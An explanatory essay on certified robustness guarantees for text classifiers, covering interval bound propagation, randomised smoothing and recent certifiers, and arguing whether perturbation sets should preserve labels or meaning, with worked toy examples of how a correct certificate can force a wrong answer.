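# Same Label or Same Meaning: What Text Robustness Guarantees Should Hold Fixed

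## What does a robustness guarantee for text promise, and who decides which edits it covers?

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are systems that sort news stories by topic. The question a classifier answers about every text is called its task. For film reviews, the task is usually sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether the reviewer liked the film, and the labels are "positive" and "negative". Researchers usually test these classifiers on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 reviews.

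Classifiers that do well on ordinary text often fail on slightly altered text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", which their ordinary classifier labeled negative. When they replaced "found" with "discovered", the classifier labeled the review positive. Researchers call an input altered to cause such a mistake an adversarial example.

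A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that no edit of a stated kind will change a classifier's answer on a given text. The idea came from image recognition, where the edits are small changes to pixel values, and a small enough change is invisible. Text has no invisible edits of that sort, and a single word can reverse a review's verdict. Somebody therefore has to specify which edits the proof covers, and the proof is about as useful as that list. One standard allows edits that keep the text's meaning, while another allows edits after which people would still give the text the same label for the task.

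### The guarantee in symbols

We write f for the classifier, x for a text and f(x) for the label the classifier returns. Correct labels must come from another source, so we imagine a labelling oracle, O, an idealised judge that returns the right human label for any text or rejects the text as unlabelable, for instance when editing has reduced it to nonsense. Nobody has such an oracle, so researchers use a dataset in which each original text x comes with a label y, and they treat y as O(x).

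The perturbation set S(x) contains all the edited versions of x that the guarantee covers, along with x itself. A certificate for x is a proof that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which researchers obtain a certificate. A text that the classifier misclassifies before any editing counts as a failure, because S(x) includes the unedited text x.

The usual way to define S(x) is synonym substitution. Each word gets a short list of permitted replacements, including the word itself, and S(x) contains every text formed by choosing one word from each list. The sizes of the lists multiply, so S(x) grows exponentially with the length of the text. Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10^31 variants per IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271. A machine that checked a billion variants a second would need about 300 trillion years to check every variant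 of the median review.

Testing therefore means searching a tiny part of the set. Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them to find one that the model misclassifies. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that review, but a better search might find one that this search missed. Accuracy under attack is thus only an upper limit on the share of reviews that the model classifies correctly under every edit in S(x), while certified accuracy is a lower limit on that share.

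### Interval bound propagation on one word

Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues brought over from image recognition, replaces the list of variants with arithmetic on ranges. A one-word review shows how this works. The word is "great", and the permitted substitutes are "terrific", "superb" and "fine". A neural network first turns each word into a vector, a row of numbers. Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, but this example uses two, with invented values.

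| Word | First coordinate (a) | Second coordinate (b) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| terrific | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| superb | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| fine | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The network has one layer with two units. The first computes a − 0.5b and the second computes b − 0.5a, and each replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). The final score is the first unit's output minus half the second's. A score above zero means "positive".

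The first step is to draw the smallest upright box that contains all four vectors. It runs from 1.2 to 2.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.6 to 1.4 in the second. The rest of the calculation uses only this box, not the four words.

Next, we push the box through the layer. The value of a − 0.5b is lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The highest a and the lowest b give 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1, so the first unit lies between 0.5 and 2.1. By the same reasoning, b − 0.5a lies between −0.6 and 0.8, so after ReLU the second unit lies between 0 and 0.8.

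The last step is to compute the worst-case score, which pairs the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second and gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. Because this score is above zero, it is a certificate that the model answers "positive" for every point in the box, and therefore for all four words.

The same two rules apply at each layer of a larger network. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) give them in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ and W⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weights. ReLU is then applied to both ends of this range. Jia and colleagues derived further rules for multiplication and for softmax, which turns scores into proportions, so they could also handle networks with attention. Certifying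 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic search took more than three hours on the same reviews.

The drawback is that the bound can be loose. In the toy case, the true worst score is 0.7, for "fine", but the bound is 0.1 because it comes from the corner of the box at (1.2, 1.4), where no word lies. If the final score subtracted the whole of the second unit instead of half, all four words would still score at least 0.6, but the bound would drop to −0.3. The classifier would still be robust on this review, but the bound could no longer certify it. A missing certificate may therefore mean that the model is fragile or only that the bound is loose.

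Jia and colleagues dealt with this by training the network to have tight bounds. Their training lowers a weighted mix of the ordinary training loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the upper bound on that loss over the whole box. They started with shrunken boxes and gradually grew them to full size, and certified accuracy was 5 points lower when they skipped this gradual start. They also added a trainable layer that moves the word vectors before the boxes are drawn around them, so that permitted substitutes fit tightly in a box. Without that layer, their convolutional network (one that scans short runs of neighbouring words) reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

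That network reached 74.2% certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, compared with 0.1% for the same network with ordinary training. Under the genetic search, the robust network's accuracy was 75.0%, less than a point above the certified figure, so the bounds were nearly tight. A simpler remedy, adding reviews with randomly substituted words to the training data, gave 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified. Robust training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. These results are from 2019 on small networks, and they matter now mainly because so much later work used the same set-up.

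### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, whereas interval methods need access to its internals. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each copy and returns the label with the most votes. The guarantee applies to this voting classifier. Two texts that differ in a few words often yield identical random copies, so their votes cannot differ by much. Suppose the alteration deletes each word with probability p, and x′ differs from x by the substitution of r words. The two copies are identical whenever the deletions remove all r changed words, which happens with probability p^r. The vote share of any label therefore differs between x and x′ by at most 1 − p^r, a bound set out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). With p = 0.9 and three substituted words, the shift is at most 0.27, so a label with 80% of the vote keeps its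 majority. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used random synonyms instead of deletions and certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for a classifier using BERT, a pretrained language model far larger than any that interval methods had handled. Because the votes come from a finite sample, such a certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95% or 99%.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing is the method that has reached large language models. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to ChatGPT-3.5 through queries alone. Their system masks some of the words, fills the gaps with near-synonyms, discards copies that fall outside the largest cluster of similar sentences, and takes a vote among the rest. On average it certified 1.58 changed words for the short film-review sentences of the SST-2 dataset, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for the school mathematics problems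 of GSM8K. These numbers are small, and the model is several generations old. They also count changes to a text that a language model has already shortened by removing the less informative words. The proof, as written, also relies on a weak assumption that two texts give the same copy once every changed word is masked. That would follow if the filler depended only on the surrounding words, but CluCERT looks up synonyms of the masked word itself, and those will generally differ when the word differs.

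Other recent work applies smoothing to other kinds of edits and models. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes more words from long texts than from short ones, and certifies against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, its median certificate covered up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than the previous best. *CertMoE* (2026) uses smoothing on mixture-of-experts language models, which route each input through only some of their parts.

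Methods that compute firm bounds still work only on much smaller systems. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify convolutional networks against character edits by limiting how much one edit can move the output. On the AG News dataset of news items, they reached 38.80% certified accuracy for one edited character and 13.93% for two, but their method does not extend to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) obtains tighter bounds than earlier work on transformers, including the compact TinyBERT, but still describes transformer verification as being at "a very early stage". *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyses a single attention head, the component that decides which words to draw information from. For an explicit list of substitutions,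 the exact worst case for that head can be computed efficiently. Finding it over the boxes drawn around such lists is NP-hard (in effect, infeasible at scale) when the word doing the attending can vary too. Nobody has extended this result to a whole model.

Accuracy reported as "certified" may also be measured under an attack rather than proved. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) proves a bound on how far a network's output can move under word substitution, using limits on both its slope and its curvature, and trains networks to keep those limits small. But the "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% it reports on Yahoo! Answers, a topic classification dataset, is accuracy under a particular attack on 1,000 texts that the network had already classified correctly. The network's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so roughly 57% of all test texts would be classified correctly both before and after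 the attack. No proof covers the individual texts in that figure, so it is an upper limit on robust accuracy, like the genetic search results above.

### Where the label comes in

Whoever compiled the substitution list for the review that reads "great" could have entered "overrated" instead of "fine". If the two words had the same vector, (1.2, 0.8), the box and the bound of 0.1 would stay the same. The certificate would still go through, even though the set would now include a review any reader would call negative. The arithmetic would be correct, but it doesn't use the oracle's answers.

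A user of the classifier wants f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ in S(x), but the certificate guarantees only that f(x′) = y. The two coincide only if O(x′) = y throughout S(x), that is, if every edit in the set keeps the label. Smoothing has the same gap, since the votes come from the classifier itself. Jia and colleagues build the assumption that edits keep the label into their formal definition of the perturbation set, which pairs each altered text with the original's label.

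Whoever builds the lists of substitutes must therefore make sure that the edits preserve the label. Jia and colleagues say they want robustness to "label-preserving" edits. For each word, they take the eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, and drop those beyond a certain distance. At test time they also drop neighbours that make the text much less probable under a language model. They had some reason to expect these substitutions to keep the label, because people had judged that an earlier version did (though chains of such neighbours eventually connect "good" to "bad"). But the method doesn't refer to sentiment, and they used it unchanged for a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the label depends on quite different words.

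Later certifiers have changed the mathematics a great deal and this part very little.

| Certifier | What S(x) contains | Answer held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Texts with any words swapped for near neighbours in a vector space | Dataset label |
| Ye and colleagues | The same, with neighbours defined by a similarity of at least 0.8 | Dataset label |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Texts within a set number of character edits | Dataset label |
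| Huang and colleagues | Texts within a set number of insertions, deletions and substitutions | Classifier's own answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Texts with up to a set number of changed words | Classifier's own answer |
| Liu and colleagues | All points within a set distance of the original word vectors | Classifier's own answer |
| Bouri and colleagues | Texts with words swapped for up to eight near neighbours | Dataset label |

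Where the last column reads "classifier's own answer", the formal property is only that the answer does not change. Researchers check separately whether the answer was right, when they compute accuracy. Wang and colleagues generate their random copies from synonyms, but their theorem covers every text with few enough changed words, whatever the new words are.

Researchers have also chosen these sets for convenience. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if any word may replace any other, the box at each position has to contain the whole vocabulary, and interval methods can prove nothing. Short synonym lists keep the boxes small. Distances between vectors are also easy to compute with, but a region of vector space may not match any set of sentences a reader would group together. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the "embedding gap".

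Some researchers who build certifiers acknowledge that they use a surrogate for sameness of meaning. Ye and colleagues write only that they expect every text in the set to mean the same to human readers, and Huang and colleagues concede that edit distance is "still a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve semantic similarity. Jia and colleagues instead set out to preserve the label, although they use nearly the same lists of neighbouring words as Ye and colleagues. This leaves open whether S(x) should track sameness of label or sameness of meaning.

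## How do "same label" and "same meaning" differ as standards?

Each standard is a rule for deciding when an original text x and an edited text x′ count as the same. The label rule needs a task before it can give a verdict. If O_T is the labelling oracle for a task T, then x and x′ share a label for T when

O_T(x) = O_T(x′),

provided that the oracle rejects neither text. The proviso matters because all rejected inputs go into one bin. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, who study images, give their oracle a "garbage class" for them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, use a similar oracle for text. For the sentiment of film reviews, it rejects a recipe for mushroom risotto, because the recipe expresses no judgement about a film. Without the proviso, the recipe would share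 a label with a string of random characters.

Under the meaning rule, two texts are equivalent if they convey the same thing, whatever task they are used for. Researchers often make this more precise with entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second follows from the first. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two sentences as equivalent if each entails the other in context. "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" pass this test. The single word "Paris" also passes, but only as an answer to a question about the French capital. They use a trained classifier to judge entailment, and when they checked it against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another. Philosophers dispute whether any definition of synonymy can succeed (Quine's doubts are the best known),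 but two-way entailment is definite enough to compare with the label rule.

Defining sameness of meaning as sameness of label on every possible task would make the meaning rule useless. One possible task is to decide whether a text is identical to x, letter for letter, so only x would share x's meaning. Anyone who adopts the meaning rule therefore has to treat some features of a text, such as its spelling or register, as not part of its meaning, even though the label on some tasks can depend on those features.

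### When keeping the meaning keeps the label

Let m(x) be the meaning of x, and suppose that the label depends only on meaning. Then O_T(x) = g(m(x)) for some rule g that maps meanings to labels. Every meaning-preserving edit leaves m(x) unchanged, so it is also label-preserving.

Meaning-preserving edits are guaranteed to keep a text's label only if the task's labels depend on meaning alone. Otherwise, there are two texts with the same meaning but different labels, and editing one into the other changes the label without changing the meaning.

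Researchers usually assume that an edit that preserves a text's meaning also preserves its correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, explain that people who design attacks on text classifiers often require edits to preserve meaning so that the correct answer stays the same. They also give an exception: if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" can keep the meaning but change the correct label. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2024) states the usual assumption explicitly, calls it "label invariance", and limits it to the datasets used in that work. That limit is right because the assumption is a claim about particular tasks and can be checked.

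An edit that preserves the label usually doesn't have to preserve the meaning. In sentiment analysis with two labels, for example, reviews that say different things can all be labeled positive. The two standards coincide when the label is itself a meaning, as in semantic parsing. A semantic parser turns a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression of the sentence's meaning that a computer can run as a query. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) defines the meaning-preserving versions of a sentence as the permitted edits for which an ideal parser would return the same logical form. This is the same-label standard, with the logical form as the label and the ideal parser as the oracle.

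### One review, four tasks

Most tasks are not like semantic parsing, and a single short review is enough to show how far the two rules can come apart. The review is "saw jaws last nite & its a great film!!", and the tasks are these:

- Sentiment: did the writer like the work? (positive)
- Topic: is the text about film, books or music? (film)
- Formality: is the text formal or informal? (informal)
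- Entailment: does it follow that the writer has seen the film *Jaws*? (yes)

The table shows what five edits do to the meaning and to each label, judged as an ordinary reader would judge them.

| Edited review | Meaning | Sentiment | Topic | Formality | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| saw jaws last nite & its a great movie!! | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| I saw Jaws last night, and it is a great film. | kept | kept | kept | flips to formal | kept |
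| saw alien last nite & its a great film!! | changed | kept | kept | kept | flips to no |
| saw jaws last nite & its a terrible film!! | changed | flips to negative | kept | kept | kept |
| read jaws last nite & its a great book!! | changed | kept | flips to books | kept | flips to no |

None of the four task columns matches the meaning column. The tidied-up review keeps the meaning but flips the formality label, so a perturbation set built on meaning would require a formality classifier to label it informal. Changing the title from *Jaws* to *Alien* changes the meaning but not the sentiment. A set built on meaning would exclude that edit, so a sentiment guarantee over that set would not show whether film titles affect the classifier's output. Changing "last nite" to "last week" would alter the meaning but none of the four labels.

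The exact wording of the task also matters. If the entailment question were whether the writer enjoyed a film last night, the *Alien* edit would keep the label and the "terrible" edit would flip it. If the sentiment question were whether the writer liked the film, rather than the work, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's oracle would reject the book review because it doesn't judge a film.

There is good evidence that people can change a sentence's formality while largely keeping its meaning. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, paid people to rewrite informal sentences from a question-and-answer website in a formal style, and produced about 110,000 pairs. Other workers then rated a sample of 500 sentences about entertainment and music. On a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), the average rose from −1.23 to 0.38. The average rating for meaning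 was 4.57 out of 6, where 4 stands for "roughly equivalent" and 5 for "mostly equivalent", so the meaning changed a little too. For example, one writer turned "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" into "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program", which is fainter praise. But many of the changes were as harmless to the meaning as those in the table. Of 50 rewrites that they examined by hand, 46% involved capital letters and 40% involved punctuation.

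Even so, the formality column is probably the least reliable in the table. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of research on rewriting text in a new style, warns that formality is highly subjective and that readers may disagree about how formal a sentence is.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built invariance tests, which apply label-preserving edits and check that a model's answer does not change. For sentiment, they swapped place names in tweets to airlines, for instance San Jose for Denver. Three commercial systems failed 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of these tests.

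Name changes were also tested on models that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Changing a name in only one of the questions should turn a duplicate pair into a non-duplicate pair, but BERT and RoBERTa missed the change in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases, respectively. Changing the same name in both questions should leave the label unchanged. These models are old, but the correct labels are still the same. Whether a name swap belongs in S(x) depends on the task and on where the name appears.

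In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of the field, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) treat label preservation as an assumption about the two correct answers, y and y′, and semantic preservation as an assumption about the change from x to x′. They note that an edit can change the meaning and still keep the label. For example, adding a distracting sentence to the passage in a reading test gives the passage new content but doesn't change the answer to the question. Other small rewrites change both the meaning and the label. Ordinary synonyms keep both, and the "wherefore" case keeps only the meaning, so all four combinations occur.

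The survey describes the two notions as only "slightly different", which seems too mild because the labels y and y′ depend on a choice of task, whereas we can ask whether the texts x and x′ mean the same before choosing one.

### Chains of similar words

Two texts have the same label when the labeling function gives the same output for both, so sameness of label is transitive. If x has the same label as x′, and x′ has the same label as x″, then x has the same label as x″. A task therefore sorts all the texts that the oracle accepts into separate classes, one for each label.

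Sameness of meaning, if there is such a thing, should be transitive too. Kuhn and colleagues define it that way, and their algorithm relies on transitivity to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing class. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (November 2026) describes a family of methods that still treat sameness of meaning as symmetric and transitive. But a trained classifier's outputs are not guaranteed to be transitive. It may classify A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C.

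The usual synonym lists are based on closeness between word vectors, not on sameness of label or meaning, and closeness is not transitive. Suppose two words count as neighbours when their vectors are at most 0.5 apart, and three words sit on a line at 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The middle word is a neighbour of both the others, but those two are 0.8 apart and so are not neighbours. Lists of nearest neighbours, such as those of Jia and colleagues, can also be asymmetric, because one word can be among another's eight nearest without the reverse being true.

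Jia and colleagues measured how far such chains extend when they considered a shortcut in which the model treats all neighbouring words as the same word. No permitted substitution could change that model's output, so it would be robust without computing bounds. But if "good" must share a vector with its neighbours, and each of those with its own neighbours, every word in the chain ends up with the same vector.

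Following the chains to the end put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words in one class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". With a single vector for all of these, a model could not distinguish praise from complaint. Of the other 30,878 words, 24,389 had no neighbours at all, so merging would have left them unchanged.

This result shows that the neighbour lists contain mistakes under either standard. If every permitted substitution in a chain from "good" to "bad" kept the meaning, the two words would be synonyms by transitivity, and if every substitution kept the label of a one-word review, they would share a sentiment. Each chain must therefore contain at least one substitution that changes the meaning and at least one that changes the oracle's verdict, either by flipping the label or by producing a word with no sentiment to label.

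The attack that Jia and colleagues built on recomputed the neighbours after every change, so a word could drift through several replacements. They prevent this drift by allowing only one substitution at each position, always starting from the original word, but their restriction doesn't identify the faulty links. A model that kept its answer fixed across S(x) for every possible one-word review x would have to give the same answer to the words at both ends of each link, and therefore to all 19,122 words in the class.

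Others have used hand-set rules to limit the chaining of synonyms. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) give each cluster of synonyms a single code. They process words from most to least frequent, and a word that links two existing clusters joins only the nearer one. They consider at most ten neighbours per word, within a distance of 0.5, and chose both limits by experiment. *Robust Encodings* (2020) reports the same problem with misspellings. Chaining puts "at" and "about" in one group, although no single typo could stand for both. The paper's remedy is an adjustable trade-off between stability under typos and fidelity (keeping different words distinct).

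Ye and colleagues follow the chains on purpose, but only to choose words for the randomly altered copies on which their classifier votes. They keep the K words closest to the original. On IMDB, with a small convolutional network, raising K from 20 to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%. At K = 1,000, certified accuracy fell to 65.13%, and accuracy on unedited reviews had dropped from 88.47% to 67.54%. In all these methods, the boundary of a group depends on a tuned number.

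### The case for each standard

The best argument for using the label as the standard is that people can observe it. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) describes the usual procedure. Three workers read each altered review and choose "Positive" or "Negative", and the researchers compare the majority's choice with the original review's label.

Asking readers about meaning is harder than asking them about labels. Morris and colleagues have readers rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, and propose an average of 4 as the pass mark. They criticise earlier studies for asking about "similarity" instead, because readers may call two sentences similar just because few words differ. A vote on sentiment can be close, but it needs no such pass mark, and readers are judging what the classifier is meant to predict.

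The label rule also fits the task more closely, since it allows harmless changes of title when the task is sentiment and excludes changes of register when the task is formality. It doesn't always require labelled data. Ribeiro and colleagues run their invariance tests on unlabelled tweets, because a tester who knows that changing the city can't affect a tweet's sentiment doesn't need to know what that sentiment is.

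The drawback is that someone has to make this judgement separately for each task. Requiring the same label also doesn't limit how much an edit may change, so researchers add a separate limit. For example, the 2019 paper on synonym encoding defines an adversarial text as one that is within a small distance of the original and has the same correct label, but gets a different answer from the model.

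Whether an edit preserves meaning does not depend on the task, so each edit needs checking only once. *perturber* (October 2026) presents a service that produces meaning-preserving edits for any task. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared 313 pairs of original and edited texts. It judged the meaning unchanged in all pairs with formatting, normalisation or padding changes, and in 74% of pairs with word changes. This required no sentiment or topic labels.

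This saving is attractive for certification because nobody can label the 10^31 variants of a typical review by hand. If the label depends only on meaning and the edits preserve meaning, the dataset's original label applies to every variant. The meaning rule also works for systems such as translators, which have no short list of labels. But an edit with a perfect meaning score can still be unsafe for a formality classifier, and with a score of 0.74, many word changes are unsafe even by the meaning rule.

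On balance, the label is the better standard for a classifier with one stated task, because the certificate guarantees that the label is correct. Unchanged meaning is useful evidence that the label has stayed the same, though the strength of that evidence depends on the task.

Researchers often mix the two standards. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) calls for preserving a sentence's semantics "according to the task". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska use a similar phrase for a looser standard. They count an edit as preserving the semantics with respect to the task as long as the oracle doesn't reject the result, so "the movie was not good" qualifies as an edit of "the movie was good", even though the label flips.

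*NLP Verification* describes a set of sentences as similar in meaning but uses their label to decide which ones belong. The paper seeks a guarantee that a chatbot will recognise when a user asks whether it is human, and it lists questions "with similar semantic meanings", including "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?". These don't mean the same, since an honest chatbot would answer yes to the first and no to the second. They belong together because both call for the chatbot to disclose what it is. The paper also reports that a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?". It treats the new sentence as one that should not be in the set because it no longer asks about the chatbot's identity.

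## How can a correct certificate force a wrong answer?

A certificate for x proves that f(x′) = y for every text x′ in S(x). If S(x) wrongly includes a text whose correct label is not y, the certificate proves that the model gets that text wrong.

A simple model shows how this happens. It gives every word a score, adds up the scores and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. In the review "This is a good film", "good" scores 0.7 and the other words add 0.8, which makes 1.5. If someone lists "bad", which scores −0.5, as a substitute for "good", then "This is a bad film" totals 0.3. That is the lowest total in the set and it is above zero, so it certifies the answer "positive" for both reviews.

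The proof is correct. The bound of 0.3 is the exact score of a real review, whereas the bound in the earlier calculation on "great" was lower than the score of any real word. So a better verifier would still certify the wrong answer. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance, meaning that the model keeps its answer although the correct label has changed.

Certified accuracy rewards the failure. Compare the model with another one that gives "bad" a score of −1.2 and is otherwise the same.

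| Score for "bad" | Total for "This is a good film" | Total for "This is a bad film" | Right about both reviews? | Certificate for the "good" review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| −1.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 | yes | no |

A model has to ignore the meaning of "bad" to count as a success on this review. Robust training also encourages this. Jia and colleagues train their networks to lower the worst loss over everything in the box. If the box contained "bad", training would tend to raise the word's score until "This is a bad film" was classified as positive.

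### Guarantees that admit any small edit

Several certifiers cover every text within a set number of edits, without using a synonym list to restrict which words can be swapped. One edit is enough to turn "good" into "bad".

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, certify classifiers against any insertion, deletion or substitution of words. On IMDB their median certificate covered two edits, which is enough to insert a "not" or replace "good" with "awful". On a dataset of spam and genuine emails, it covered six. They concede that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and that sentiment may depend on "a single adjective", whereas fake news detection relies on features of the whole article. Smoothing also reduced accuracy most on IMDB, from 93.47% to 88.26%, and they suggest that single words such as "not" may be the reason. The guarantee probably suits spam detection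 better, since a couple of extra words rarely turn an advertisement into a genuine message.

The length of the text matters too. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, certified more than half of the texts in SST-2 against changes to any two words, and more than half of those in AG News against changes to any five. Changing two well-chosen words would reverse the sentiment of many of the short sentences in SST-2. If a certified sentence can be reversed this way, the certificate proves that the model will give the reversed sentence the original label, which is now wrong. News items are longer, but changing five words might still turn a report on a football club's results into one on its share price.

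Changing a single character can also flip the correct label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify against character edits using the margin, the gap between the score of the correct label and the score of a rival. If one edit can move the margin by at most G, a text with margin g keeps its label for g/G edits, rounded down. "The show is now worth watching" and "The show is not worth watching" differ by one character but have opposite labels. A model that labels both correctly must change its label in one edit, so its margin on each is smaller than G, too small to certify even one edit. If a model's correct label for one text is certified for one edit, the model must mislabel the other text.

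*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still presents the number of character edits as the proper distance for text, calling it "a principled foundation" for discussing limits of this kind in language models. The number of edits is a sound basis for the mathematics, but it is the same whether "not" becomes "now" or "nut".

### When two texts share an edit

Two certificates can also be incompatible. Suppose x and x′ have different correct labels, y and y′, and some text z belongs to both S(x) and S(x′). A certificate for x requires f(z) = y, and a certificate for x′ requires f(z) = y′. A model assigns z only one label, so no model can have both certificates.

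This argument holds for any architecture, training method and amount of computing power, even if z has no correct label.

The problem doesn't require antonyms either. Ye and colleagues assume that synonym lists are symmetric, so each word appears on the lists of all its synonyms. Suppose the lists make "simple" a synonym of both "clear" and "simplistic". "The plot is clear" is praise and "The plot is simplistic" is a complaint, but both perturbation sets contain "The plot is simple". Each substitution looks harmless on its own, but together they leave one of the two reviews without a certificate.

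When S(x) contains every text within r edits of x, the sets around two texts overlap whenever the texts are at most 2r edits apart, because some text about halfway between them is within r edits of both. Turning "good" into "bad" takes three character edits, so with r = 2 the sets around "This is a good film" and "This is a bad film" overlap. Both contain "This is a gad film", which a reader would take for a typing error, so no model can be certified at that radius on both reviews.

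Overlaps limit certified accuracy. If a test set of 1,000 texts contains 100 separate pairs that conflict in this way, at least 100 texts must go without a certificate, so no model's certified accuracy can exceed 90%. Certifiers that hold the classifier's own answer fixed, rather than the dataset label, can certify both texts in a pair, but then f(x) = f(z) = f(x′), so the model is wrong about x or x′ even before any edits.

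Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a similar statistical ceiling for images. Even the best possible classifier has some error rate, called the Bayes error, because some pictures are ambiguous. One of their examples looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Requiring a single answer across a whole neighbourhood in effect spreads each class into its surroundings, so the classes overlap more and the Bayes error grows. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The best methods had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Their ceiling depends on an estimate of how the classes are distributed, whereas the overlap argument needs only two texts and their sets.

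### The nearest text with a different label

How far can a guarantee reach before it includes a flipped label? Tramèr and colleagues answer this for images, and their definition carries over to any distance d between texts. For a text x with label y,

ε*(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) for which O(x′) is a label other than y.

Rejected texts don't count. If d is the number of changed words, ε* is 1 for "This is a good film".

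They then define two ways a model can fail within a radius ε of a correctly classified input. A sensitivity-based adversarial example is an input within the radius for which the model's answer changes. An invariance-based adversarial example is one for which the model's answer stays the same although the oracle gives a different label. They define sensitivity-based examples without the oracle because they assume that nothing within the radius changes the correct label. Where that assumption fails, a model that rightly calls "This is a bad film" negative counts as having been fooled.

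The assumption would be easy to satisfy with the right distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input that shares x's label is closer to x than every input with a different label. Counting changed words does not give an aligned distance. Changing one word turns "This is a good film" into "This is a bad film" and reverses the sentiment, while "I loved every minute of it" has the same sentiment as the original but shares no words with it.

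With a misaligned distance, no radius works. If the radius reaches ε*(x), a model that is robust throughout it must misclassify the nearest label-flipping text. A smaller radius leaves out some texts that share x's label, and the model can still misclassify those. For "This is a good film", the only radius that avoids excessive invariance is zero, which covers only the original review.

Even a perfect classifier, which would make neither kind of mistake, could never be certified at a radius of ε*(x) or more. Choosing one radius for a whole dataset is also hard, since ε* varies from text to text. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance instead is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

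### Where the idea came from

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples while studying image classifiers that had no robustness training. They built a network that can run backwards, turning any final-layer output into an image. The final layer holds as many numbers as the image, but only one number per class affects the answer. They combined the class numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards on the result.

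The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A search-based version of the attack produced the same failure in ResNet-152, a standard network. The paper attributes much of the failure to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using enough information to predict the label but not for using everything that bears on it.

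Those images could differ from the originals by any amount. A year later, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the small changes that models are trained to withstand. They argued that this training can itself make a model excessively invariant. In the extreme case, a classifier gives the same answer to every input. It is perfectly robust wherever that answer is right, because no edit can change it, but it misses every change of label.

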